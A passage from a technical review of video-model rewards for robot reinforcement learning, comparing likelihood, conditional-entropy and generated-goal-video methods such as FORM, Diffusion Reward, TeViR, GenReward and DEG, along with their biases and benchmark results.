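Yang and colleagues then used XIPER to score recorded episodes of the real arm moving at random. The scores rose and fell with the true task reward, but they didn't train a policy on these scores, in simulation or on the robot. An agent trained on the scores could exploit the mistakes of two models instead of one, for example by finding a position that the translation redraws as a successful reach.

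### Subtracting the agent's own likelihood

FORM, whose reward is the expert model's log-likelihood minus that of a model of the agent, handles irrelevant differences without masks or translations. Jaegle and colleagues tested this by adding on-or-off features to the state vectors of DeepMind Control tasks. The features were unrelated to the task and stayed fixed for a whole episode. The expert recordings used a limited set of combinations of these features, while the agent could encounter any combination.

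Jaegle and colleagues varied the number of lights and the size of the pool. Eight lights have 256 possible patterns, so a pool of ten covers about 4% of them. Sixteen lights have 65,536 patterns, so a pool of ten covers only about 0.015%.

| Setting | FORM | GAIfO with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 lights, 10 expert patterns | Maintained its performance | Much worse |
| 16 lights, 100 expert patterns | Good on most tasks | Already much worse |

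The exception for FORM with 16 lights was Humanoid Stand, where behavioural cloning handled the lights well, although it generally did worse than FORM. Regularising GAIfO in another way, by restricting how much information its classifier can use, didn't make it robust either.

In one comparison on Walker Run, Jaegle and colleagues trained agents with a light pattern from the expert recordings and with a new one. FORM's predictions and its agent's behaviour barely changed between the two. The GAIfO agent largely failed at the task, and its behaviour depended strongly on the pattern.

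Jaegle and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what the two rewards measure. When a classifier judges pairs of successive states, its ideal score is the log of how common the pair is for the expert compared with the agent. This score has two parts:

ln [p_expert(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) / p_agent(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)] = ln [p_expert(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ) / p_agent(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)] + ln [p_expert(xₜ) / p_agent(xₜ)]

FORM's reward compares how the expert and the agent continue from the same state. It leaves out a second term, which compares how often each of them is in that state. If the lights show a pattern that the expert recordings never contained, this second term is extremely low whatever the agent does next. The GAIfO version in the main experiments scored single states, so its reward depended entirely on how common each state was.

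This also explains why the size of the pool matters. With ten random patterns, the chance that a particular light is in the same state in all of them is only 0.2%. The expert videos will almost certainly show each light both on and off, and always steady within an episode, so the expert model can learn that a light stays as it was. With only one pattern, a light that is off in every video fits both this rule and "this light is always off". The opponent's score in Pong poses the same problem, since it was 0 in every expert video. Jaegle and colleagues report that FORM remained stable down to ten patterns, but not with one.

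The subtraction handles a different kind of distraction, such as a randomly flickering light, to which both models assign equally low likelihood. The two penalties cancel, as they would for the slight background change in the earlier 64-code example.

A new colour is a harder case, because the agent's model soon learns to predict it while the expert's model stays frozen. If the expert model gives a grey patch a probability of 0.001 and the agent model gives it 0.99, the subtraction leaves a penalty of 6.9 nats. A pixel version of FORM would therefore cancel the penalty for a recoloured robot only to the extent that the expert model had learned that colours persist between frames.

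Ren and colleagues also subtract a second log-likelihood, but they train the second model on the original data with some of the symbols replaced at random, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the specific patterns and preserves the general statistics. The score is

ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the specific patterns remain. This method recognised unfamiliar data much better than the plain likelihood did, on both DNA and images.

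For a recoloured robot, a background model of this kind may work better than a model of the agent. It would be trained on altered expert videos and then frozen, so grey would be as unfamiliar to it as to the expert model, and more of the penalty could cancel. It also wouldn't need training throughout reinforcement learning, as a model of the agent does. But it wouldn't supply the entropy term that makes FORM's objective a KL divergence, and Ren and colleagues used it only to detect unfamiliar data, not to reward an agent.

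It is also unclear how much of FORM's robustness comes from the subtraction. Jaegle and colleagues compared FORM with adversarial imitation and behavioural cloning, but not with a version that had only the expert model, which would resemble VIPER with state vectors instead of video. The lights never changed during an episode, so an expert model that had learned this would have predicted them well by itself, leaving little surprise for the second model to cancel.

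## Scoring by conditional entropy or by generated goal videos instead

A likelihood reward depends on the frame that the agent has just produced, so it falls when the video model gives that frame a low probability, even if the agent's move was correct. Diffusion Reward, by Huang and colleagues, leaves that frame out of the calculation and gives a high reward when the recent frames make the next one easy to predict. Newer methods generate a video of the whole task and reward the agent for behavior that resembles it.

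### How Diffusion Reward computes its score

The conditional entropy reward is the negative entropy of the model's prediction for the next frame:

r = −H(p(· | past)) = Σₓ p(x | past) ln p(x | past)

where x runs over all possible next frames. This is the likelihood reward averaged over the frames that the model expects. If the model predicts heads with probability 0.9, the likelihood reward is −0.105 for heads and −2.303 for tails, while the conditional entropy reward is −0.325 whichever comes up.

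No program can add up the terms for every possible frame, so Diffusion Reward estimates the sum from a sample:

1. An encoder like VIPER's compresses each of the last two frames into an 8×8 grid of codes.
2. A video diffusion model starts from a grid of random codes and turns it into a possible next frame in ten denoising steps, with the two earlier frames as context.
3. The program estimates the log-probability of this generated frame.
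4. It standardises the result against the scores of the expert videos.
5. It adds the RND bonus and the sparse task reward.

The log-probability is itself an estimate, because many denoising paths can lead to the same frame and the model doesn't give their exact total probability. Huang and colleagues use a variational bound, which needs only the path the program took. At each denoising step, the bound compares the model's probabilities for the slightly cleaner codes with the probabilities implied by how training adds noise, and the score is higher when the two agree more closely.

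The published pseudocode calculates the entropy before the environment responds to the agent's action, so the action can affect only the entropy rewards of later steps.

The method relies on the model being less certain after unfamiliar behaviour. To check this, Huang and colleagues generated several next frames from the same history and measured how much they differed using LPIPS, a perceptual distance. The average distance was 0.017 for expert histories from the training set, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, 0.065 when three quarters were random, and 0.060 when all were random. The score can thus be used to separate expert from non-expert behaviour, but it may not be reliable for ranking bad behaviour against very bad behaviour.

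### The waiting expert under both scores

In the example of the expert who waits before moving, the arm has a 0.1 probability of starting to move in each frame of waiting, and every frame after it starts is certain. The table shows how the total rewards over 20 frames change.

| Behaviour | Likelihood reward | Conditional entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never moving | −2.11 | −6.50 |
| Moving at once | −2.30 | −0.33 |
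| Copying the expert's timing | −2.86 | −2.86 |

Never moving was the best policy over this period under the likelihood reward, but it is the worst under the entropy reward. An arm at rest might start to move at any time, and that uncertainty lowers the agent's reward in every frame. Moving at once ends the uncertainty, and the surprising first movement no longer brings an extra penalty.

The copying agent gets the same average from both scores. Its frames follow the model's distribution, so averaging over the frames that occur is the same as averaging over the frames the model expects. But copying still isn't the best policy, and the entropy reward is no better than the likelihood reward at making the agent match the expert's distribution.

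### Predictable situations in place of predictable frames

An entropy reward is still biased toward predictability, but it leads the agent to avoid histories that could continue in many ways, whereas a likelihood reward leads it to avoid improbable frames. If the expert chooses at random between four cups, being in the position just before the choice lowers the agent's reward by 1.39 nats, whichever cup it then takes. The agent can avoid this penalty by never reaching that position.

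Standing still can also once again earn more reward than moving. Suppose the expert starts to move with a probability of only 0.01 per frame, so a frame of waiting has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and small random variations in the movement have an entropy of 0.1 nats per frame. Waiting then earns more per frame than moving like the expert, under both scores.

The entropy reward also has its own weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. Fumbling a grasp lowers the agent's reward only if the frames that follow make the model uncertain. The agent that drove its cart out of view would probably score well here too, since an empty picture is easy to predict.

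Li and colleagues tested both rewards on altered videos of real robots. They used 16 expert episodes from Bridge, a public dataset, and 16 from their own robot. In one test, they duplicated frames so that the scene kept stopping.

| Change to the expert videos | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated frames, Bridge | +7.0% | +0.9% | −21.1% |
| Duplicated frames, own robot | +5.3% | +6.8% | −26.4% |
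| Looped segment, own robot | +0.7% | +7.4% | −1.0% |
| Shuffled chunks, Bridge | −6.0% | −0.7% | −16.8% |
| Shuffled chunks, own robot | −11.8% | −2.5% | −9.2% |

Duplicating frames raised the rewards from both VIPER and Diffusion Reward, though the increase for Diffusion Reward on Bridge was small. Switching to entropy therefore doesn't seem to have removed the bias towards scenes that don't change. Duplicating frames lowered the reward from DiTaR, which is based on the change in a score rather than its level.

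Diffusion Reward also barely responded to the order of events. On Meta-World videos, shuffling nearby frames lowered its score by 0.6% and VIPER's by 10.2%. This makes sense because Diffusion Reward never compares the prediction with what happened next.

Another sign of the bias comes from the original experiments. When Huang and colleagues plotted the reward over the expert's videos, it dropped at the end of two door tasks, just as the expert was finishing. They suggest this is because the door's motion is hard to model. An agent that maximised this reward alone would have a reason to stop before the door moved.

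### Results on Meta-World and Adroit

Huang and colleagues tested the method on seven Meta-World tasks and three Adroit tasks. They trained the video model on 20 expert videos per Meta-World task and 50 per Adroit task, without task labels. Averaged over five runs, Diffusion Reward improved success by 38% on Meta-World and 35% on Adroit over the best baseline. Its lead was largest on the Adroit door-opening and nail-hammering tasks. VIPER did worse than RND and AMP.

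Every agent in this comparison also received the sparse reward for completing the task, so the experiment measures how much each video reward helps when added to that reward. It doesn't test learning from video alone.

Other groups have had mixed results with the method, even with a task reward:

- Li and colleagues added it to a sparse reward and an RND bonus. Its average success rate was 13.1% on 12 Meta-World tasks and 30.8% on four ManiSkill tasks, below VIPER on both and far below the same agent with no video reward.
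- *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* reports that it raised success on Meta-World's Reach from 25% to 60%, but lowered it on Adroit's Door from 60% to 0%.

Door was one of the original agents' best tasks. The settings differed in each case, and the weight on the exploration bonus may explain some of the failures. Li and colleagues used the same weights for all their video rewards, whereas Huang and colleagues had tuned theirs for Diffusion Reward. Even so, a reward that works only with careful tuning is hard to use on a new task.

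### The video model, the score and the noise

Diffusion Reward differs from VIPER in both its video model and its score. To separate the effects of these differences, Huang and colleagues trained agents with all four combinations of video model (transformer or diffusion) and score (likelihood or entropy). They kept the image encoder the same and averaged the results over the Door and Hammer tasks. Both changes helped, and the diffusion model with the entropy score did best.

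The diffusion model predicted better than VideoGPT. On videos of a real robot hand, its average perceptual error was 0.060, compared with 0.102 for VideoGPT. In simulation, both models' errors were below 0.007.

On expert videos that the model hadn't trained on, VIPER's reward fell sharply even though the behaviour was just as good, while entropy scores stayed close to those for the training videos. Overfitting could explain this. An overfitted model makes confident predictions that turn out slightly wrong, which lowers the likelihood of the new frames but leaves the entropy almost unchanged. Because the entropy score doesn't measure how well predictions match the actual next frame, it can miss harmful differences as well as harmless ones.

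The test is also harder to interpret because Diffusion Reward estimates entropy from one random sample, so its reward for the same history varies, whereas the likelihood of a given frame is fixed. When the researchers removed the randomness from the sampling, performance dropped to roughly the level of the diffusion model scored by likelihood. Averaging four samples should estimate entropy more accurately, but it made learning stall for a while partway through. The researchers conclude that the noise helps the agent explore.

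If so, some of the entropy score's advantage may have little to do with entropy. A fairer test would add noise of the same size to the likelihood reward. The evidence is also thin, because these experiments covered two tasks with three runs each.

### Unseen tasks and real robots

Huang and colleagues then used the reward, without retraining it, on five Meta-World tasks that were not in the expert videos, where it clearly outperformed VIPER and RND. It also outperformed VIPER on most of three additional tasks. Across 15 unseen tasks, expert behaviour still received higher rewards than poor behaviour, though the gap was smaller than on the training tasks.

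These tasks had new objects, but the same robot arm. A reward that recognised a purposeful reach towards an object would help on most of them, and the sparse task reward could then teach the agent what to do once it got there. A small test with AMP supports this explanation. Its discriminator, trained on closing a door and then frozen, gave fair results on opening a drawer, though Diffusion Reward did better. The researchers suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise reaching.

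The first real-robot test of Diffusion Reward used a hand picking up a bowl. Ten expert videos scored higher than ten random ones, which is an easy test. In the second test, policies learned to press a button from recorded data, with each reward model trained on 50 expert videos. The policy trained with Diffusion Reward did much better than the one trained with VIPER and could press the button in a new position. The learning algorithm also copied recorded actions, so the reward only had to indicate which actions were worth copying. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, the two rewards gave much closer results.

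### TeViR: comparing the agent with a generated video

Likelihood and entropy are both computed one frame ahead, so they can indicate that the agent's current movement is plausible, but not how much of the task remains. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a short video of the complete task and rewards the agent for progressing through it.

At the start of each episode, a diffusion model receives the first camera image and a description such as "Open a drawer." It generates a sequence of eight frames that runs from the starting position to the finished task. An encoder turns the agent's frames and the generated ones into vectors, and the program compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The reward has three parts:

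- The distance reward is the similarity between the agent's current frame and the closest generated frame that it has reached so far.
- The progress reward is 0.125 times that frame's position in the sequence, plus 1 if the agent's frame closely resembles the last one.
- The exploration bonus comes from RND.

A pointer marks the generated frame that the agent currently has to match. It advances by one frame when the agent's view is similar enough to that target, so the agent can't skip to the end. An agent that never moves can still collect nearly the full distance reward, because its view keeps matching the first generated frame. But it earns less than an agent that advances through the frames, so the agent has an incentive to advance that a likelihood reward doesn't provide.

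Chen and colleagues compared TeViR's reward with VIPER and Diffusion Reward on eight Meta-World tasks, without any task reward. Within 2 million steps, TeViR did well on all eight tasks, while VIPER and Diffusion Reward failed on most of them. The Diffusion Reward agent learned to close a door but then lost the ability. This comparison directly tests learning from video, which the original Diffusion Reward experiments did not. The 2-million-step limit also makes it a test of speed, since VIPER-style agents have trained for 10 million steps on DeepMind Control.

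The paper reports average gains of 49.1% on Meta-World and 29.0% on two real-robot tasks. It describes both as achieved without a task reward, but the real-robot agents did receive one, from a classifier that detected success. They reached 100% on both tasks, compared with 65% and 90% for agents with only the classifier's reward. The 29.0% is the relative gain in the average, from 77.5% to 100%.

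TeViR trains its generator on 30 expert videos per task from each of three cameras, rather than on web-scale video. Training took about 20 hours on one GPU. Users also have to set a similarity threshold and, in simulation, a weight for each camera on every task.

### Errors in the generated video

An agent that follows a generated video also follows the video's mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by replacing some generated frames with irrelevant ones or putting frames in the wrong order. They compared TeViR with UniPi, which converts a generated video directly into actions. The table gives success rates.

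| Share of wrong frames | TeViR, pressing a handle | TeViR, closing a window | UniPi, pressing a handle | UniPi, closing a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| 12.5% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The agent can recover from some errors because it learns by trial and error, whereas UniPi carries out whatever its video implies. But one bad frame in eight (12.5%) still cut the agent's success rate on the window task by 40 percentage points. VIPER doesn't have this problem because its model only scores frames that really occurred.

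### GenReward: a large pretrained generator

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, introduces GenReward, which uses CogVideoX, a 5-billion-parameter video generator trained on a large collection of general video. The researchers fine-tune it on robot videos and have it generate a goal video from an image and a text prompt.

GenReward compares the agent with this video in two ways. Every 128 steps, CogVideoX's encoder turns 16 of the agent's past frames and 16 frames of the goal video into vectors, and their cosine similarity becomes the video-level reward. For the frame-level reward, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, picks the generated frame that best fits the task description. DINOv3, a large image encoder, converts this frame into a vector. Another network then estimates how likely the agent is to eventually reach that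 goal, given its current state and action.

The program adds both rewards to the environment's own, which in the main experiments was the dense, hand-written reward of Meta-World. On three of the five tasks, the paper gives these average returns:

| Task | Dense reward only | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Out of Hole | 193 | 582 |
| Bin Picking | 398 | 822 |
| Shelf Place | 154 | 814 |

The goal videos came from a generator fine-tuned on Bridge, whose real robots and kitchens look nothing like Meta-World. It would be impressive if the agent had learned about the task from these videos, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. The video-level reward has a weight of 0.01 and is given twice in a 256-step episode, so with the published settings it can add at most 0.02 to a return in the hundreds. Removing it still lowered performance, but the paper averages results over ten episodes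 and doesn't report how much they vary between training runs.

Faulty goal videos also helped. On another task, Pick Place, the return was 574 when objects in the goal video jumped from place to place, compared with 796 for good videos and 454 for the dense reward alone. This may be because partly correct goals are still useful, or because part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the goal video shows.

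The paper also compares GenReward with Diffusion Reward, though not with VIPER. GenReward scored higher on all four tasks tested with DrQ-v2, but by widely varying margins. It scored 782 to Diffusion Reward's 28 on a walker walking task with distracting backgrounds, and 821 to 776 on a hopper standing task. For these two tasks, the generator worked from text with no fine-tuning, so nobody had to collect expert videos. This is the main attraction of large generators, because a likelihood reward always needs recordings of the desired behaviour.

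Most of the extra computation happens before reinforcement learning begins. Fine-tuning CogVideoX took seven days on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. After that, a training run of a million steps took 106 hours, compared with 102 hours for the dense reward and 109 for Diffusion Reward.

### Learning from three to five expert videos

Large generators can also reduce the number of expert videos needed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, fine-tune Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator, on three to five clips of the task. Before fine-tuning, it could interpret the scene but had not learned how the robot arm moves. Their method, DEG, then generates a new guide video for each episode, starting from that episode's first image.

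One part of its reward is the change in similarity to the current target frame i:

r = S(t, i) − S(t − 1, i)

An agent gets no reward from this formula for holding still. Moving away from the target and back gives no net reward either, because the loss cancels the gain. The other part of the reward is given only once per stage, when the agent's view very closely matches a later frame. It makes the agent precise at moments such as hooking its gripper behind a drawer handle.

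With no task reward and a limit of 500,000 steps, DEG clearly beat VIPER, Diffusion Reward and TeViR on 10 of 12 Meta-World tasks. It tied with TeViR on closing a door, and every method succeeded at closing a drawer. When Liu and colleagues added a success reward, DEG matched Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards on most of 16 tasks.

The comparison depends on an encoder that is insensitive to the flaws of generated video. Liu and colleagues found that DINOv3 matched generated frames poorly with real frames of the same moment and gave similar vectors to moments that the reward must distinguish, so they trained a small encoder on the expert clips. They say slow generation is the method's main bottleneck, but lowering the resolution to speed it up may make the generator fail.

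### Using a large model's own likelihood

Large generators have learned a lot about video and might replace VideoGPT as the source of rewards. Exact likelihoods are impractical for most of them, so the reward would have to use the denoising error instead. TADPoLe, an older method, rewards agents using the denoising predictions of a large pretrained model, but that model generates single images from text. In the GenReward experiments, TADPoLe did worse than the other methods, and its agent never touched the object it was supposed to pick up.

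DiTaR comes closest among the 2026 methods. Its score is a denoising error. Li and colleagues use Wan2.2's video encoder but not its generator. They train a much smaller network to predict the encoder's output after a second compression, which is meant to keep only what matters for the task. The reward compares two moments, and they use the same two noise samples for both to limit random variation.

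Replacing DiTaR's compression with an ordinary compressed representation lowered the average success rate on Meta-World from 94.3% to 67.2%. This suggests that the denoising error of an unmodified generator, which covers everything in the picture, would make a much weaker reward. DiTaR also still needs the sparse task reward.

Others keep the pretrained generator but discard its probabilities. In *ViVa*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain Wan2.2 to output a single number for how much of the task remains. They label each recorded episode a success or a failure, and the correct output halfway through is 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. A robot trained with these estimates averaged an 80% success rate at folding shirts, packing boxes and tidying paper rolls. Having the model also predict future images made its estimates less accurate.

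### The place of likelihood rewards in 2026

Likelihood rewards are now a small part of research on robot rewards. A November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 reward models and sorts them by what they estimate, such as success, progress or a preference between two attempts. The 114 include TeViR but not VIPER or Diffusion Reward, which appear in a short account of rewards that don't use large pretrained models. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), lists likelihood and conditional entropy as ways to get rewards from a video model, and cites one work for each. As an alternative, it describes having a vision-language model judge the frames, which generalises better but can produce false judgements.

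*TOPReward* (2026) still uses a log-probability as the reward, but for a judgment about the video instead of for its frames. It shows a vision-language model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes a given task, and uses the log-probability that the model's next word is "True" as the reward. An unusual route to the goal therefore needn't lower the reward. *Dream2Reward* (2026) replaces likelihood with a comparison between the predicted change that a successful robot would cause and the change that occurred.

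Work on frame likelihoods does continue, for example in XIPER by Yang and colleagues, but most recent papers use VIPER as a baseline.

The newer rewards are also biased. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which the robot moved without achieving anything or undid its progress. Most of the progress scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task, so they could keep rising after the robot had dropped the object.
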